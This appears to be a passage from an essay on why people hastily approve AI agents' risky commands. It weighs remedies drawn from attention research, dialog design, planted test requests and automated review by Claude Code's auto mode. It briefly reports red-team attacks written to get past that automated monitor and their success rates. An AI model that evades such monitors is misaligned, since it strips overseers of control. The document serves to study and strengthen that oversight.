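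In Bedi's task, people had to identify the digit to know which key to press. An approval prompt could work similarly if it had one approve button for commands that only read data and another for commands that change or send something. Software that correctly classified the command could reject a click on the wrong button and ask again. Just swapping the buttons' positions would be less similar to Bedi's task, because people could find the right button without reading the command.

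If nine commands in ten only read data, though, people would probably start pressing the button for those commands out of habit, as participants did with the common key in the 90–10 version, where they also didn't slow down after an error. Two buttons would also slow down harmless approvals. Even when both keys were equally common, Bedi's students pressed the wrong one for about 6% of go digits, and anyone who made that mistake on a prompt would have to answer it twice.

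### Alerts

If people approve harmful requests because their attention has drifted, an alert might bring it back. Researchers have tried this in the SART, using regular beeps to remind people to concentrate. But Bedi notes that when errors fell in a 2004 study by Manly and others, people also responded more slowly, so they may have become more cautious rather than more attentive.

Steinkrauss, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, gave feedback when people seemed to be hurrying. Participants pressed for pictures of cities and held back for mountains, which made up 15% of the pictures. Whenever three correct presses in a row were unusually fast for that person, the word "Correct!" or "Incorrect" appeared under each of the next five pictures. People slowed down after the feedback, but they might have returned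 to their usual pace anyway, so in one experiment the researchers sometimes hid the feedback for comparison.

Software could detect hasty approvals in a similar way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, or spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones. Either pattern could also mean that a reviewer has become more skilled, so it would be a reason to check but wouldn't prove carelessness.

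Alerts would probably prevent few of the mistakes that Anthropic's testers made, since the testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. To prevent more, an alert would have to make people more careful than they were at the start. Steinkrauss and colleagues also cite research in which sound alerts annoyed drivers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could also use to judge the reviewers' performance.

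### Dialogs that hold back the click

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that draw people's eyes to the important part. They hired people online to review games, without telling them the study was about security. One game appeared to need new software, and a fake installation window named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". In some versions, people could not click "install" until they had waited, swiped the mouse across the publisher's name or retyped it. Each of the 2,277 people who reached the window saw one version.

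In a separate experiment, 872 people answered the same dialog repeatedly. At first, the text that the designs drew attention to showed only a count of the dialogs so far. Later it told people to press "no" to finish early. The last column of the table gives the share who did so the first time this message appeared. The d′ values are rough estimates from the installation rates.

| Dialog | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | d′ | Noticed the new message at once |
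|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a wait | 60% | 31% | 0.7 | 59% |
| Swipe across the text | 56% | 36% | 0.5 | 58% |
| Retype the text | 60% | 32% | 0.7 | 73% |

People who saw the plain window hardly distinguished between the real publisher and the fake one. People who saw the other designs installed software far less often from the fake publisher, but only slightly less often, if at all, from the real one. The designs therefore improved people's judgement rather than just discouraging them from installing software.

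The yellow text worked well on people who saw it once, but it was almost useless after many repetitions. About six in ten people with the plain or yellow dialogs never pressed "no". When the message changed after only 22 plain dialogs, just 13% of people noticed immediately. Many users of AI agents see more than 22 prompts in a day.

*Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, compared people who had seen the dialog many times with people who had seen it less often. When the dialog had no special design, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Repetition also reduced the benefit of some of the special designs, but not of the two that forced people to interact with the text. So making people do something with the text seems to remain effective longer under repetition than making it conspicuous.

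Before approving an AI agent's request, a person might have to retype the name of the folder a command would delete, or the address a file would go to. This should help people who don't read requests but would recognise the danger if they did. The software must be able to pick out the important part, and the method fails when no part of the request looks dangerous, as with an ordinary build command that runs malicious code.

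Reading the important part doesn't always stop people from going ahead, either. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" to install the software, 31 did. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 picked the name from a list, so most seem to have known what the name was and installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd spelling but still installed the software often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

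A wait can also reduce harmful approvals by making people give up. In another experiment, a game requested access either to all the files on the computer or only to a website cookie. With the plain dialog, 51% of people granted access to the files and 57% to the cookie. With a moving highlight and a ten-second wait, the figures were 19% and 24%. These results don't suggest that the wait helped people tell the requests apart, though the groups that waited had fewer than 40 people each.

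Swiping took people a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five once they had learned how. It still added three or four seconds per dialog, or five to seven minutes a day for someone who sees 100 prompts. Retyping took the longest. Users who find such steps tiresome may switch the prompts off, as many already do, so the steps make most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

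When the danger lies in earlier steps, the prompt has to explain it. The summary of consequences that reduced unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues does this. People who saw it correctly answered 82% of questions about the request, compared with 57% for people who saw a conventional prompt. But their average score on a workload questionnaire was 43 instead of 27, and the extra time per decision would add about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. The summary didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with it, the same number as with a full log.

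### More frequent reasons to refuse

People make fewer SART errors when no-go trials are more common, so one remedy is to plant harmless test requests that a careful person would refuse. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that people who miss them could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Their paper proposes these measures without testing them. Anthropic's test shows that a request can be planted safely, but each tester got only one, so the test can't show whether planted requests make people more careful.

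In the SART, one trial in nine is a no-go trial. To match that rate, someone who receives 100 real approval requests a day would also need about 12 planted requests that should be refused. If each took 16 seconds, the median for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the planted requests would take about three minutes a day.

The best-bias formula gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit of planting bad requests. If their share rose from one in 1,000 to one in nine, someone with a d′ of 2.0 would approve 52% of the bad requests instead of 99%. Someone with a d′ of 0.8 would still approve nearly all of them. Planted requests are therefore a good remedy for people who can recognise danger but have stopped expecting it.

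Planted requests could also teach people to recognize harmful commands, because software can flag a missed one immediately. But if every planted request is an obvious command to wipe a database, people may learn to catch only those and keep approving harmful commands that look ordinary.

Planted requests are less useful for judging individuals. Someone who catches half of them will miss three in a row one time in eight, so a rule that triggers retraining after three misses would often retrain people who were just unlucky. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may start working to score well on the measure. A reviewer might refuse anything unusual to pass the tests, and the agent's user would have to deal with the needless refusals.

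Asking only about doubtful actions also makes bad requests a larger share of the prompts, without planting any. But they may still be rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter sends the person 20 of every 1,000 requests, including 90% of the harmful ones. Only about one prompt in 22 would be harmful. But a person who would otherwise see 100 prompts a day would see two, and could spend several minutes on each.

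People may not use that time. With Yan's simulated assistant, people who had set rules saw fewer prompts but approved more of the excessive actions they were asked about. The remaining prompts would have to make clear why the software was unsure.

### A chance to take it back

If SART participants noticed 99% of their errors and could undo those, an error rate of 38% would fall below 1%. Software could let users undo approvals by holding an approved command for a few seconds before running it, or by saving a copy of whatever the command will change.

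Delaying an approved command helps only if people realise their mistake before it runs. A few seconds is enough for someone who approves a command to wipe a database and immediately notices the error, but no delay will help someone who believes a malicious command is safe. Keeping a copy of the original files gives people longer to notice, which helps those who skip the prompt but inspect the result later. Restoring those files can't undo the harm if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

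Holding each approved command for five seconds would delay the agent by about eight minutes over 100 approvals, though the person could do something else in the meantime. It would probably annoy people less than having to retype part of each request. The number of approvals people took back would also set a minimum for the number of slips.

### Moving the check to software

Automated review can block a harmful command whether the person is hasty, inattentive or unable to understand it, so it doesn't depend on knowing why people click. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The published totals can also be used to estimate what would have happened if auto mode and the testers had shared the work.

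| Who decides | Dangerous commands that go ahead |
|---|---|
| Tester alone | 86% |
| Auto mode alone | 11% |
| Both must approve | 10% |
| Auto mode, but the tester can overrule each block | 87% |

Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053. Letting them overrule every block would have eliminated the benefit of automated review, because they approved most of the commands that auto mode blocked. The result in that last row depends on people treating a warning from auto mode like any other prompt, but they might take more care with a rare prompt that explained why auto mode had blocked the command.

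After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode is supposed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

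Software also misses things, especially when someone tries to fool it. Apollo Research, which tests AI safety, wrote attacks meant to get past auto mode, and the share that succeeded fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the system. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where an agent's files came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of attacks that did damage fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

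Auto mode is a small burden on users compared with the other remedies. It removes most interruptions, and although it uses some extra computing for each action, Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for this. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose to adopt it and may differ from others in other ways.

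Some decisions still need a person because, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out, users may know things that the software doesn't, such as whether they trust the people who run a particular wireless network. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rarely need to step in lose the skills to do it well, and suggest that reviewers regularly do some of the agent's work themselves.
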